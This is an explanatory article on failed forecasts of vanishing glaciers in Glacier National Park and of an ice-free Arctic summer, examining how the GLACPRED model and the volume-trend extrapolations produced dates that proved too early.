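# Failed forecasts of vanishing glaciers and Arctic sea ice, and what they say about predictions of catastrophe

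## Glaciers, sea ice and what makes a forecast checkable

Glaciers and Arctic sea ice have both shrunk a great deal over the past half century, and scientists, officials and campaigners have several times named a year by which some of that ice would be gone. The two most famous failed forecasts were that the glaciers in Montana's Glacier National Park would disappear by 2020 and that the Arctic Ocean would lose its summer sea ice by 2013.

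Readers need to know what a forecaster was measuring to judge a missed date. A "gone" glacier can be one that has melted away or one that has only stopped moving. By the usual definition, an "ice-free" ocean can still have ice covering an area almost as large as Egypt.

### Glaciers and mass balance

A glacier is a body of snow and ice that flows under its own weight. It forms where some of each winter's snow survives the summer, piles up over several decades and turns to ice. Most glaciers in Glacier National Park are small cirque glaciers, which lie in bowl-shaped basins high in the mountains, according to *Status of Glaciers in Glacier National Park*, by the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors them.

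A glacier's mass balance is the difference between the mass it gains in a year from snowfall, wind-blown snow and avalanches and the mass it loses to melting. Glaciologists give it in metres of water equivalent, the depth of water that the gained or lost ice would make if it melted and spread evenly over the glacier. *Glaciological measurements and mass balances from Sperry Glacier, Montana, USA, years 2005–2015* (Clark, Fagre, Peitzsch and colleagues, 2017) reports that at Sperry, one of the park's best-studied glaciers, an average winter added 2.92 metres and an average summer removed 3.41. The average annual balance was −0.40 metres, which does not exactly match the sum of the seasonal averages. Over the 11 years the glacier lost 4.37 metres of water equivalent, or nearly five metres of solid ice across its whole surface.

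The yearly deficit is small compared with the winter gain and summer loss that produce it, so it varies widely from year to year. In 2025, USGS recorded the second-largest loss at Sperry Glacier since measurements began there, while Wolverine Glacier in Alaska gained mass for the first time since 2012.

Sperry's area fell by only 0.08 square kilometres in roughly the same period as the 4.37-metre loss, according to the National Park Service. Outlines traced from aerial photographs and satellite images miss much of the ice loss, because a glacier can thin from above while its edge hardly moves. USGS compares a thin glacier with one twice as thick. If, to use invented numbers, the two are 20 and 40 metres thick and each loses a metre a year, the first vanishes after 20 years. By then the second has lost half its volume but may still cover most of its original area. Nobody has measured the ice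 depth of most of the park's glaciers, so their volume cannot be calculated directly.

Area can also mislead in the other direction, because extending a glacier's early, fast retreat in a straight line can predict its end too soon. A glacier retreats quickly where it is thin and spread out, then more slowly once what remains lies high in its cirque, where steep walls shade it and avalanches and drifting snow feed it. The retreat can slow even as the air keeps warming.

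### Why the number of glaciers depends on a cutoff

Counting glaciers requires a minimum size. In the park, USGS scientists use 0.1 square kilometres, about 25 acres, because a smaller patch of ice generally lacks the mass to move. They use area as a proxy for thickness, which is harder to measure. USGS says ice usually has to be at least 100 feet (30 metres) thick to flow. The cutoff is a guideline, since some smaller glaciers still move and some larger ones have stopped. According to USGS's *Is there a size criterion for a glacier?*, there is no global standard. Researchers who estimate the world's total ice volume often use a cutoff of 0.01 square kilometres.

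With the cutoff of 0.1 square kilometers, and including unnamed glaciers, the park had 80 glaciers around 1850 and 32 in 2005. Of the 37 named glaciers that USGS tracks, 26 met the cutoff in 2015, down from 35 in 1966. Three of those 26 exceeded it by about an acre or less, so a few warm summers could lower the count by three while hardly changing the amount of ice in the park. The 11 named glaciers below the cutoff held about 5 percent of the total area, based on figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency (2021).

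The count can also rise without any new ice. USGS long counted 25 named glaciers. Then sharper satellite images from 2015 showed that rock debris hid more than half of Siyeh Glacier, and the count rose to 26.

Whether a forecast about Boulder Glacier came true would depend on its wording. The glacier lost 85 percent of its area between 1966 and 2015, and the Flathead Beacon, a Montana newspaper, reports that it is now classed as a perennial snowfield that no longer moves. A forecast that Boulder would cease to be a glacier would have been right, but a forecast of bare rock would have been wrong, at least so far.

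### Sea ice: extent, area and volume

Sea ice is frozen seawater, and it can form in a single winter, while a glacier takes decades. Arctic sea ice grows until March and shrinks until September. In 2026 it peaked at 14.29 million square kilometres on 15 March (International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, *Record-Low 2026 Arctic Sea Ice Maximum*, 2026). By 12 September it had lost about two thirds of that area and was down to 4.60 million (US National Snow and Ice Data Center, *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest*, 2026). Forecasts of an ice-free Arctic normally concern the September minimum. Even after a summer with no ice at all, the ocean would freeze again in winter.

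The figures above are for sea ice extent. Satellite data are used to estimate how much of each cell in a grid of the ocean is ice, and some cells are tens of kilometres across. Extent counts the full size of every cell that is at least 15 percent ice, while sea ice area counts only the icy share of each cell. In *What is the difference between sea ice area and extent?*, Scott gives the example of a grid of 25 cells, each one square kilometre. Of these, 21 are at least 15 percent ice, so the extent is 21 square kilometres. Four of those 21 cells are 18, 31, 67 and 20 percent ice, and together they add four square kilometres to the extent but only 1.36 to the area.

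NSIDC prefers extent because pools of meltwater on top of the ice can easily register as open sea on satellite sensors. That error lowers the measured area, but it affects the extent only if it brings a cell's measured ice cover below 15 percent.

Neither measure includes thickness. Volume does, so it can fall even while the ice covers the same area of ocean. In *The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030*, Heuzé and Jahn (2024) describe simulations in which the winter ice area barely changed while the total mass of the ice clearly dropped. The distinction matters here because, as Jahn, Holland and Kay (2024) recount in *Projections of an ice-free Arctic Ocean*, one of the failed Arctic dates, 2016 give or take three years, came from a 12-year trend in volume.

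### What "ice-free" means

Early studies used "ice-free" almost literally, to mean an extent of zero. But the thickest ice, north of Greenland and the Canadian islands, lasts for more than a decade after the rest of the ocean is clear in September. Researchers therefore agreed to call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when it has less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice. The 2026 minimum was more than four times that threshold.

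Even with the threshold fixed, two choices remain. One is whether it applies to sea ice extent or area. Area is always the smaller figure, so it falls below the threshold first. In the climate models that Jahn and colleagues selected, it did so eight years earlier on average, and 47 years earlier in one case.

The other is the period of time. Most studies use the average for September, but the ice will first dip below the threshold on a single day. If the extent falls to 0.9 million square kilometres for one week but averages 1.3 million for the month, that year has ice-free days but no ice-free September. In a large set of runs of one climate model, Jahn and colleagues found that the first ice-free day came on average four years before the first ice-free September. The gap ranged from zero, in 44 percent of the runs, to 18 years. A newspaper could therefore correctly report an "ice-free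 Arctic" while a forecast about the September average was still unresolved.

### Projections, forecasts and the noise in the climate

Much of the writing on future ice confuses projections with forecasts. A projection describes what a model shows will happen under a stated scenario, which is an assumed course of emissions, temperature or policy that researchers feed into the model. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, without making it conditional on a scenario. Notz and Stroeve (2018), in *The Trajectory Towards a Seasonally Ice-Free Arctic Ocean*, conclude that the ocean will become ice-free in summer before mid-century unless emissions fall rapidly. This is a projection, but without the "unless" clause it would be a forecast, because it would also predict what governments and industries will do. If emissions did fall rapidly and the summer ice survived, the forecast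 would be wrong but the projection would not.

A second distinction is between the forced trend, which is the part of a change in the ice caused by outside drivers such as greenhouse gases, and internal variability, which is the fluctuation the climate produces by itself over years to decades as winds and ocean currents shift. Satellites record only the combination of the two.

The typical September minimum of Arctic sea ice in recent years is 34 percent below the average of the early 1980s, according to *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman 2026). Jahn and colleagues judge that a loss on this scale would not have been possible without greenhouse gas emissions, although internal variability probably added to it. The minimum has shown no significant trend since 2007, although the 20 lowest minimums on record are those of the last 20 years. A flat stretch like this is compatible with a continuing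 forced decline, because internal variability can temporarily offset the forced loss as well as add to it.

Internal variability, the chaotic behaviour of the climate, also limits how precisely anyone can date the first ice-free September. It alone spreads the possible timing over about 20 years, and better models will not remove that spread. A forecaster who names a single year by which the event will have happened, without a range or a probability, is claiming more precision than is possible.

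### Five things a dated claim needs

Before anyone can score a dated claim, it has to specify an event, a threshold, a date, a condition and a probability. Here is an invented sentence that has all five:

*If the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions stay at or above their 2025 level until 2035, there is a 70 percent chance that, in at least one September up to and including 2035, the average Arctic sea ice extent will be below 1 million square kilometres.*

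The table takes away one element at a time.

| Left out | What the claim becomes | Why nobody can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "the Arctic's ice will be below 1 million square kilometres" | The figure could refer to extent or area, and to one day or a whole month. |
| Threshold | "the average September extent will be very low" | One reader would call the 2026 extent very low already, and another would wait for open water. |
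| Date | "some September will be ice-free" | However long the ice lasts, the event may still be to come. |
| Condition | the same sentence without its "if" clause | If emissions fall and the ice survives, the forecaster can reply that the claim assumed high emissions. |
| Probability | "a September could be ice-free by 2035" | "Could" fits both outcomes. |

The predicted event is also poorly defined for the park's glaciers. The Park Service no longer gives a year for their disappearance, and in explaining why, it asks whether "gone" should mean inactive or disappeared. A small glacier just above the size cutoff could become inactive many years before it disappears.

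If a forecast depends on a condition, such as a level of emissions, and that condition isn't met, the forecast is void and counts neither for nor against the person who made it. A forecaster who means the claim to hold whatever happens to emissions can say so, and the claim can then be judged regardless.

Probability is the part of a forecast most easily lost in public statements. One miss doesn't refute a forecast given a 70 percent chance, since about three in ten such forecasts should miss. Judging the forecaster fairly requires many forecasts, and stating a number for each makes that possible. When Heuzé and Jahn reported that a few of their simulations reached an ice-free day within three to six years, Scientific American ran the headline *The Arctic Could Be Functionally Ice-Free in Just a Few Years*. In the article, Jahn called this "a very unlikely event". Both statements are true,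 and extensive Arctic ice in 2030 would not contradict either of them.

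## The forecast that Glacier National Park would lose its glaciers by 2030

The 2030 date comes from a computer model that Myrna Hall, of the State University of New York, and Daniel Fagre, a USGS ecologist stationed in the park, published in the journal BioScience in 2003. They ran it for one basin in the park under two scenarios, and in the faster one every glacier in the basin had disappeared by 2030. This was a projection that depended on a particular course of warming, but people repeated it as a forecast for all of the park's glaciers. The researchers later informally moved the date up to 2020.

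### How the model worked

Hall and Fagre chose the Blackfoot–Jackson Glacier Basin because it has the park's largest concentration of glaciers and a fairly complete record of their retreat. Five named glaciers lie on the peaks around it: Blackfoot, Jackson, Harrison, Pumpelly and Sperry. Two geologists, Carrara and McGimsey, had already mapped where the ice ended in various years between 1850 and 1979. They used old photographs, field notes, tree rings and moraines, the ridges of rubble that a retreating glacier leaves behind. On their maps, the ice in the basin shrank from 21.6 square kilometres in 1850 to 7.4 in 1979, and 17 of its 27 glaciers disappeared.

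Hall and Fagre worked with glacier area because they had no long record of mass balance measurements. Fieldwork at Sperry Glacier did not begin until 2005. They digitised the maps and interpolated between the dated ice edges to get one area figure for each decade.

Next they used multiple linear regression to find the weather that best accounted for those figures. This method finds the weighted sum of several inputs that comes closest to an observed quantity. The local weather record allowed them to do this for 1900 to 1980, with temperature and precipitation averaged over 11 years around the start of each decade. The best pair of inputs they tried was mean July and August temperature and annual precipitation. Together these had a correlation of R = 0.96 with glacier area, which means they accounted for 92% (R²) of its variation.

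The 92 percent fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the regression had at most nine data points, one per decade from 1900 to 1980. Hall and Fagre used these points to estimate three numbers (a weight for temperature, a weight for precipitation and a constant), after picking the best two inputs from a longer list. Summers also warmed while the glaciers shrank, and two series that each trend in one direction correlate strongly even if they are only loosely connected. Warm summers melt ice, but nine points cannot establish how much ice a degree of warming removes, or whether it removes as much from a small glacier high in its cirque as from a long tongue of ice in a valley.

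The model built on this regression was called GLACPRED, and it moved forward from 1980 in steps of ten years. In each step it did the following:

1. It took the summer temperature and precipitation that the scenario gave for that decade.
2. It used them to calculate how many square kilometres of ice would melt.
3. It ranked the grid cells at the edges of the glaciers by how likely they were to melt. Elevation, which stood in for temperature, counted twice as much as the steepness of the slope or the direction it faced.
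4. It removed the likeliest cells, ranked the new edge cells and continued until it had removed the total from step 2.

Elevation, slope and direction therefore affected where the ice disappeared first, but not how much of it disappeared. None of the steps used ice thickness. Each cell was either glacier or bare ground, so deep ice took no longer to clear than thin ice.

### Two futures for one basin

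For the fast scenario, Hall and Fagre used a prediction by the US Environmental Protection Agency that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by 2030. They combined it with global warming of 2.5°C by 2050 and 3.3°C between 1990 and 2100, and with somewhat more winter precipitation. For the slow scenario, they left out the effect of emissions, extended the average warming from 1850 to 1980 of 0.0035°C a year in a straight line to 2100, and held precipitation constant.

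| Year | Fast: July–August mean (°C) | Fast: melt in the decade (km²) | Fast: ice left (km²) | Slow: July–August mean (°C) | Slow: melt in the decade (km²) | Slow: ice left (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 16.61 | 1.16 | 5.05 | 16.56 | 0.20 | 6.01 |
| 2000 | 16.78 | 1.15 | 3.89 | 16.59 | 0.21 | 5.80 |
| 2010 | 17.01 | 1.45 | 2.44 | 16.63 | 0.21 | 5.59 |
| 2020 | 17.30 | 1.82 | 0.62 | 16.66 | 0.21 | 5.38 |
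| 2030 | 17.66 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 16.69 | 0.21 | 5.17 |

Both results surprised Hall and Fagre. They had expected the extra snow in the fast scenario to slow the loss, but the glaciers still disappeared. In the slow scenario, they had expected the glaciers to keep melting at the 1980s rate and vanish by the middle of this century. Instead, 3.71 square kilometres of glacier remained in 2100, enough to last until 2277 at the same rate.

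In 1990 the summers of the fast scenario are only 0.05°C warmer than those of the slow one, and the weather is wetter, yet nearly six times as much ice melts. This is probably because melt in GLACPRED depends on how much the summers warm during a decade and hardly at all on how warm they already are. In both scenarios, the ice lost after 1990 divided by the warming over the same years is about 6 square kilometres per degree. A regression of area on temperature would be expected to produce similar ratios, because it assigns a certain area of ice to each temperature. If the warming stopped, the melting in the model would stop in the same decade. Real glaciers respond later, and Hall and Fagre reported a lag of 10 to 25 years in the basin.

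This rule largely determined the date. The model started in 1980 with about 6.2 square kilometres of ice, so roughly one degree of summer warming was enough to clear the basin, however deep the ice was. The model's ten-year steps also partly explain the year 2030. In the model, only 0.62 square kilometres remained in 2020, and the next decade's warming could have melted 2.29. At an even rate of melting, the last ice would have gone in late 2022.

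Applying the result to the whole park required another assumption. According to the National Park Service, some experts reasoned that because the Blackfoot and Jackson glaciers are relatively large, the others would probably be gone by the time those two had melted completely. The record does not support the idea that a glacier's size determines how long it lasts. Between 1966 and 2015, Agassiz Glacier, one of the park's largest at the start of that period, lost 54 percent of its area, while Gem, the smallest, lost 24 percent and Piegan, also small, lost 13 percent.

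### What happened to the ice

USGS has since traced the outlines of all the named glaciers for four different years. In *Varied Snowcover Extent Diagnostic of Glacier NP Glacier Climate Response*, the glaciologist Mauri Pelto lists the areas of four of the basin's five glaciers, in square kilometres:

| Glacier | Around 1850 | 1966 | 1998 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackfoot | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
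| Harrison | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Jackson | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sperry | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Total | 15.4 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Pelto's list doesn't include Pumpelly, but the glacier's area can be estimated from how much it shrank. It lost 26 acres between 1966 and 2015. According to USGS, this was 10 percent of its area and the smallest reduction of any named glacier in the park. Pumpelly therefore covered about 0.95 square kilometres in 2015, which brings the total for the five glaciers that year to between 5.7 and 5.8 square kilometres.

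The fast scenario leaves about 1.5 square kilometres of ice in the basin in 2015, if we take the midpoint of its values for 2010 and 2020. The actual glaciers covered nearly four times that area.

The two figures may not cover exactly the same ice. Hall and Fagre's basin also contained remnants of former glaciers, and mapping methods have changed. *Glacier Retreat in Glacier National Park, Montana*, an earlier USGS survey by Key, Fagre and Menicke, put Harrison at 1.06 square kilometres in 1993 and Pumpelly at 0.72 in 1979. The later USGS data put Harrison at 1.8 in 1998. It cannot have grown that much in five years, so the mappers must have drawn the boundary differently, and the earlier survey counted only the main body of each glacier. Such differences could account for about one square kilometre across the basin. Subtracting all of it would still leave three times as much ice as in the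 fast scenario.

The starting figures also differ. Carrara and McGimsey's maps gave 7.4 square kilometres for 1979, but GLACPRED began 1980 with 6.2. If it had begun with 7.4 and melted the same amount each decade, it would have had 2.7 square kilometres left in 2015, less than half the real area. The basin would still have had no glaciers left by 2030.

The slow scenario, which projects about 5.5 square kilometres of ice in 2015, looks much more accurate, partly because its starting figure was low. The five glaciers lost about 1.8 square kilometres between 1966 and 2015, or nearly 0.4 a decade, while the slow scenario projects a loss of only 0.21 a decade. That is too low by almost half, though the fast scenario's rate was at least three times the actual one.

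The match also doesn't support the slow scenario's assumption about the climate. Under that scenario, summers in the basin would warm by about a quarter of a degree between 1980 and 2030, as if greenhouse gases had no effect. A model that melts too much ice per degree can still produce the right glacier area if it is given too little warming, because the two errors cancel.

The fast scenario assumed that carbon dioxide would double by 2030, which will not happen. That does not excuse the forecast, because carbon dioxide entered the model only through temperature and precipitation, so the warming is what matters. *The Melting World*, a 2013 book by Christopher White, reports that Hall later compared the scenario with the temperatures of 1990 to 2007 and found that the real warming had been twice as fast. The Wikipedia article *Glaciers in Glacier National Park (U.S.)* quotes the passage. This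 evidence is second-hand and covers only 17 years, and the 2003 paper had described local warming since 1980 as modest and mostly confined to winter. If Hall's comparison is right, the scenario had too little warming, and with the real temperatures GLACPRED would have predicted an even earlier loss of the basin's glaciers.

According to the same book, the ice had shrunk by 1998 almost to the 2.44 square kilometres projected for 2010, which was one reason for moving the date to 2020. In 1998 Blackfoot and Jackson together covered 2.4 square kilometres, but the five glaciers covered about 6. This claim may be based on comparing the area of two glaciers with a projection for the whole basin.

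It is not yet 2030, so the original forecast has not strictly failed. But the four glaciers in the table lost only about half a square kilometre between 1998 and 2015. For the forecast to come true, the basin would have to lose more than ten times as much in the next 15 years.

The forecast was right that the park's glaciers would shrink. USGS found that all 37 named glaciers shrank between 1966 and 2015, by 39 percent on average, and ten lost more than half their area. In 2015, 26 were still above the size threshold described in the previous section. The smaller glaciers lost proportionally more area. According to EPA's *Glaciers in Glacier National Park* (2021), the 26 larger glaciers accounted for 83 percent of the area lost since 1966, so the other 11 accounted for 17 percent, though they held only 5 percent of the remaining ice in 2015.

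### Why the model melted the ice too fast

USGS says its earlier models predicted the glaciers' disappearance too early because they did not account for the existing volume of ice or for other physical factors that control how a glacier responds to warming.

Thin ice loses area much sooner than thick ice at the same melt rate, and GLACPRED's melt rule came from a period when there was a lot of thin, low-lying ice. Carrara and McGimsey found that the ice edge retreated by less than 7 metres a year before 1910, more than 100 metres a year between 1926 and 1932, and more than 90 metres a year from then until 1942. The retreat then slowed, and the Jackson and Blackfoot glaciers advanced slightly between 1966 and 1979.

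The ice that disappeared in those fast decades was unusually exposed. Key and colleagues explain that the larger glaciers had once extended down out of their cirques, into more sun and warmer air. As they shrank, they broke into separate pieces, and the pieces left in sheltered hollows then changed little. One of these is the Salamander, an apron of ice that split off from Grinnell Glacier before 1929. Hall and Fagre fitted a single rule to the whole period, and so in effect assumed that the sheltered remnants would keep losing area as readily as the exposed ice had.

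Shade, avalanches and drifting snow protect ice high in a cirque. When the glaciers were large, these affected only the upper part of the ice, but now they affect much of what is left. USGS's *Glacier margin time series (1966, 1998, 2005, 2015) of the named glaciers* (2017) warns that this complicates "the simplistic assumption that more warming equals faster ice melt". Fagre, one of the two people who built GLACPRED, was the dataset's first author.

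Caitlyn Florentine and colleagues reported this effect at Sperry Glacier in a 2018 paper, *Local topography increasingly influences the mass balance of a retreating cirque glacier*. A regression on regional weather misses this influence because weather stations record the region's temperature and snowfall, but not how much snow blows or slides onto a particular glacier. A relationship that held when the glacier was large may not hold after it has retreated into its cirque. More decades of the same kind of data would therefore not necessarily have fixed GLACPRED.

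Snow supply may matter even more than shelter from the heat. Key and colleagues suggest that some of the park's glaciers persist mainly because of where they lie in relation to storms and drifting snow. Harrison and Pumpelly are consistent with this, since they have lost far less of their area than the north-facing Jackson and Sperry, even though facing roughly south should put them at a disadvantage. Harrison is also the highest of the five glaciers, and Jackson is the lowest.

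Pelto tested the glaciers' prospects in another way, by looking at how much of each one still had snow on it late in the summer. Snow that survives until autumn adds to the glacier, and bare ice only loses mass. As a rule, a glacier needs snow on more than half of its area at the end of the melt season to hold its size. From satellite images taken in August, he estimated the snow cover in three years of heavy melting:

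| Glacier | 1998 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison | over 80% | about 80% | about 60% |
| Blackfoot | about 60% | about 60% | 50% |
| Jackson | about 50% | about 40% | 30–40% |
| Sperry | about 30% | about 20% | under 20% |

Pelto concludes from this that Sperry cannot survive in the present climate, but that Harrison and Blackfoot can and will last until at least 2050. He had objected to the 2030 date before, arguing that Harrison and Blackfoot, the park's two largest glaciers, were retreating slowly and still kept their snow. In an earlier assessment of 15 of the park's glaciers, he judged that ten would disappear and that five were shrinking only a little.

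His method is better suited to showing which glaciers will outlast the others than to predicting when they will disappear. The images come from the middle or end of August, and the snow usually reaches its minimum in September, so the figures for the end of the season are lower. Blackfoot, at 50 percent in August 2015, was probably below the threshold by the end of that season. Even a glacier that can survive in the present climate may not survive in the climate of 2050.

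Even a glacier that cannot survive may take a long time to disappear. Sperry Glacier gained mass in 2008, 2011, 2012 and 2016, according to USGS's *Glacier Retreat in Glacier National Park, Montana* (2019), but these gains did not make up for its losses in other years. In 2010 Joel Brown, Joel Harper and Neil Humphrey published a model of Sperry alone that included the depth and flow of its ice. Depth determines how much ice there is to melt at each point, and ice flowing downhill replaces some of what melts near the lower edge. Under the warming they considered most likely, they expected the glacier to last until at least 2080, which they called a conservative estimate.

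Sperry is one of the five glaciers in Hall and Fagre's basin, so the two models' predictions for the same ice differ by half a century or more. The models were published seven years apart, and both groups expected substantial warming. The later model had the advantage of accounting for the glacier's thickness, but it needed ice-depth data, which are lacking for most of the park's other glaciers. That may be why the park's date came from a simpler model of a whole basin.

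### Why the count for 1850 is sometimes 80 and sometimes 150

Accounts of the park's decline often describe a drop from 150 glaciers in 1850 to about 25 today. Both numbers have a basis, but they are counts of different things.

The figure of 150 glaciers is an estimate that Carrara and McGimsey published in 1981. Chelsea Martin-Mikle and Fagre later mapped the old moraines on detailed satellite images and counted 146, including every glacier larger than 0.01 square kilometres. With the usual cutoff of 0.1 square kilometres, the historical count falls to about 80. The modern figure of 26 uses the higher cutoff and also leaves out unnamed glaciers.

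| What is counted | Around 1850 | 2005 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All glaciers over 0.01 km² | 146 | 51 | 65% |
| All glaciers over 0.1 km² | 80 | 32 | 60% |
| 150 in 1850 against 26 named glaciers in 2015 | 150 | 26 (in 2015) | 83% |

Only the first two rows compare like with like. They show a severe loss, but a smaller one than the third.

Some sources give slightly different numbers, such as 82 and 34 for the higher cutoff or 144 and 49 for the lower one. The difference is always two, so it may come from Grant and Stanton glaciers, which some USGS datasets include even though they lie just outside the park.

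Snowfields can also inflate a count. Key and colleagues found 83 bodies of ice and snow larger than 0.1 square kilometres inside the park on the USGS maps of 1968. That is more than the number of glaciers of that size in 1850, even though the glaciers had been retreating for a century. The 83 included patches of lasting snow, and only 34 were named glaciers.

### What researchers expect now

Researchers have pushed the date back by decades, but they still expect the park to lose nearly all of its glaciers. USGS cites a 2019 study of World Heritage glaciers by Bosson, Huss and Osipova, who used a physical model to project that the park's ice would almost completely disappear by 2100. USGS adds that ice thickness, shade and wind may change the exact timing, but that glaciers this small have little protection against a warming climate. Cutting emissions would allow some larger glaciers elsewhere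 to last beyond 2100, but the National Park Service acknowledges that the cuts may come too late for Montana's glaciers.

Because the park's glaciers are small, they will keep shrinking under a wide range of emissions, which makes their eventual fate easier to predict than that of larger glaciers. Their size also makes it harder to predict the year they will disappear, because a few winters of heavy snow drifting or a shaded hollow of unknown depth can change the date by many years on a glacier smaller than a square kilometre.

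Erich Peitzsch, a USGS researcher who has studied the region's snow and ice for more than a decade, was somewhat more hopeful in a public talk in December 2025. In *Though diminished, glaciers may persist through end of century*, a report for the Daily Inter Lake newspaper, Smalley (2025) quotes him as saying that there will still be ice in the mountains at the end of the century. He expected Sperry to be smaller by then and thought Grinnell might be gone. Most of what remained, he said, would probably look more like permanent patches of ice than real glaciers.

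That is compatible with the World Heritage study if "almost completely gone" refers to the amount of ice and Peitzsch was talking about whether any would be left. Whether the park still has glaciers also depends on the definition. In the same talk, he said the park would have glaciers until the end of the century, although the USGS definition excludes patches of ice that no longer move.

Peitzsch compared the glaciers to a party balloon slowly losing air. Their outlines are shrinking more slowly than before because the low, sunny ice has already gone, but they are still getting thinner. Measuring area alone therefore understates current losses. In GLACPRED, relying on area alone made the forecast of future losses too high.

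USGS is preparing an inventory that will estimate the mass of the park's glaciers as well as their area. Smalley reported in December 2025 that Peitzsch expected it within about a year. In September 2026 the USGS page on the status of the glaciers did not yet include it, and the most recent area measurements for all the named glaciers were still from 2015.

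## The forecasts of an ice-free Arctic summer between 2013 and 2020

The model behind Glacier National Park's 2030 date left out ice thickness. Wieslaw Maslowski and Peter Wadhams, the two scientists best known for early forecasts of an ice-free Arctic summer, used ice volume, which includes thickness, but their dates were still too early. They assumed that the volume would keep falling at least as fast as it had been until no summer ice remained.

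Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, first forecast an ice-free Arctic summer for 2013, then for 2016, plus or minus three years. Wadhams, an ocean physicist at the University of Cambridge, forecast one for 2015, then for several later years. The lowest average September sea ice extent on record is still the 3.57 million square kilometres of 2012, more than three times the usual threshold for an ice-free ocean.

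### Why an early date looked plausible

In September 2007 the ice extent averaged about 4.3 million square kilometres. This was almost 40 percent below the 1979–2000 average, according to *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues, 2012). The average decline in the models used for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lagged the observed decline by about 30 years. Mark Serreze of NSIDC had once accepted the models' dates of 2070 or 2100 for an ice-free summer, but after 2007 he thought 2030 was reasonable.

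Unusual winds and clear skies explained much of the record low in 2007. The next four years set no new record, but in 2012 the ice shrank far below the 2007 level. Serreze said that the weather that summer had been unremarkable apart from one big storm in August, and that the ice was now so thin that the winds no longer mattered. *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice-free?* (Verity, 2012) quotes him and other scientists who were revising their dates.

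The decline also seemed to be speeding up. Maslowski and colleagues report that the September ice extent shrank by 6.5 percent per decade from 1979 to 2001, 8.6 percent from 1979 to 2005, 10.2 percent from 1979 to 2007 and 12 percent from 1979 to 2011.

The volume of the ice was falling even faster than its extent. The best-known estimate comes from PIOMAS, a University of Washington computer model of the ice and ocean that uses weather and satellite data. Schweiger, Lindsay and Bitz reported in April 2012 that it showed a 75 percent drop in September volume between 1979 and 2011. September extent fell by about 35 percent over the same period, so the average thickness of the remaining ice must have fallen by roughly 60 percent.

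Sea ice extent and volume have to reach zero on the same day. If volume was on course to get there much sooner than extent, then either extent would soon collapse or the loss of volume would slow down. Maslowski and Wadhams expected the collapse, and they had some reason to, since thin ice takes less energy to melt. But no one could tell from the volume figures alone which would happen.

### Maslowski's dates: 2013, then 2016

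Maslowski's first public statement, at a seminar in 2006, was conditional. He reported that, according to models, the Arctic had lost a third of its ice volume between 1997 and 2002. He said the trend had continued through 2005 and that, if it persisted for another 10 years, "we could be ice free in the summer". Joe Romm, a climate blogger in the audience, took this to mean 2016 and quoted the statement in ThinkProgress' *Another big climate bet*.

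Maslowski had dropped the condition by December 2007, when he spoke to the American Geophysical Union. Grist quotes him as referring to "our projection of 2013 for the removal of ice in summer". He said the projection did not account for the low minimums of 2005 and 2007, so it might be "already too conservative". In August 2008 he told The Observer that the Arctic "is going to be ice-free in summer in five years" (*Meltdown in the Arctic is speeding up*, 2008). The newspaper made an exception for a few outcrops near Greenland and Canada, but neither statement included a threshold or a probability.

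*New Study on Arctic Sea Ice* (Satterfield, 2007) reported from the 2007 meeting that Maslowski believed climate models projected too slow a loss of ice because they underestimated the heat that ocean currents carry into the Arctic. In an example from the 2012 paper, one global model carried about 17 terawatts of heat north through the Fram Strait, between Greenland and Svalbard, compared with about 45 in his more detailed regional model. But the regional model only reconstructed the past, using recorded weather. The date came from extending a straight line through the model's past ice volumes, according to Gavin Schmidt (2025) in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*. Maslowski's argument about ocean heat was a reason to expect faster loss than the climate models projected, but it did not show that the loss would follow a straight line.

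By March 2010 the forecast date was 2016, plus or minus three years. In ThinkProgress' *Arctic death spiral*, Romm reports that Maslowski later defined ice-free, in an email interview, as a drop of more than 80 percent in volume from the 1979–2000 summer average, with some ice perhaps surviving north of Greenland and eastern Canada into the 2020s. This test of volume is very different from a threshold of 1 million square kilometres of extent. In 2011, September volume in PIOMAS was already 75 percent below its 1979 level, while the extent was still about 4.6 million square kilometres. The 75 and 80 percent figures have different baselines and are not directly comparable, but the ocean could clearly lose 80 percent of its ice volume and keep a wide, thin cover.

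### The arithmetic behind 2016

The 2012 paper contains the only full account of the calculation. Maslowski and colleagues joined the autumn volumes from their regional model, for 1996 to 2004, to satellite estimates running to 2007. The rest takes three steps:

1. Between 1996 and 2007 the October–November volume fell by 1,120 cubic kilometres a year.
2. In the autumn of 2007 slightly less than 9,000 cubic kilometres remained.
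3. At 1,120 a year, 9,000 cubic kilometres last about eight years. The paper has nine, "or until 2016 ± 3 years", for a nearly ice-free summer.

The words "at this rate", just before the date, make the estimate conditional. The paper also acknowledges high uncertainty and calls the estimate a lower bound, meaning the early end of the range of possible dates.

The range of three years either way looks too narrow given the paper's own figures. The standard deviation given for the trend is 2,353 cubic kilometres a year, twice the size of the trend itself. Taken at face value, a decline one standard deviation faster would eliminate the ice in under three years, while a change of the same size in the other direction would mean the ice was growing.

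The paper also contains trends for other periods. Applying each of them to the same 9,000 cubic kilometres in autumn 2007 gives very different dates:

| Years and data used | Change in volume (km³ a year) | When 9,000 km³ would run out |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1996, regional model | +109 | never |
| 1979–2004, regional model | −343 | about 2034 |
| 1996–2004, regional model | −1,636 | early 2013 |
| 1996–2007, model and an earlier satellite estimate | −1,256 | about 2015 |
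| 1996–2007, model and a later satellite estimate | −1,120 | late 2015 |

The third row is probably closest to what Maslowski had in 2007, before he added the satellite data, and it gives the year he named then.

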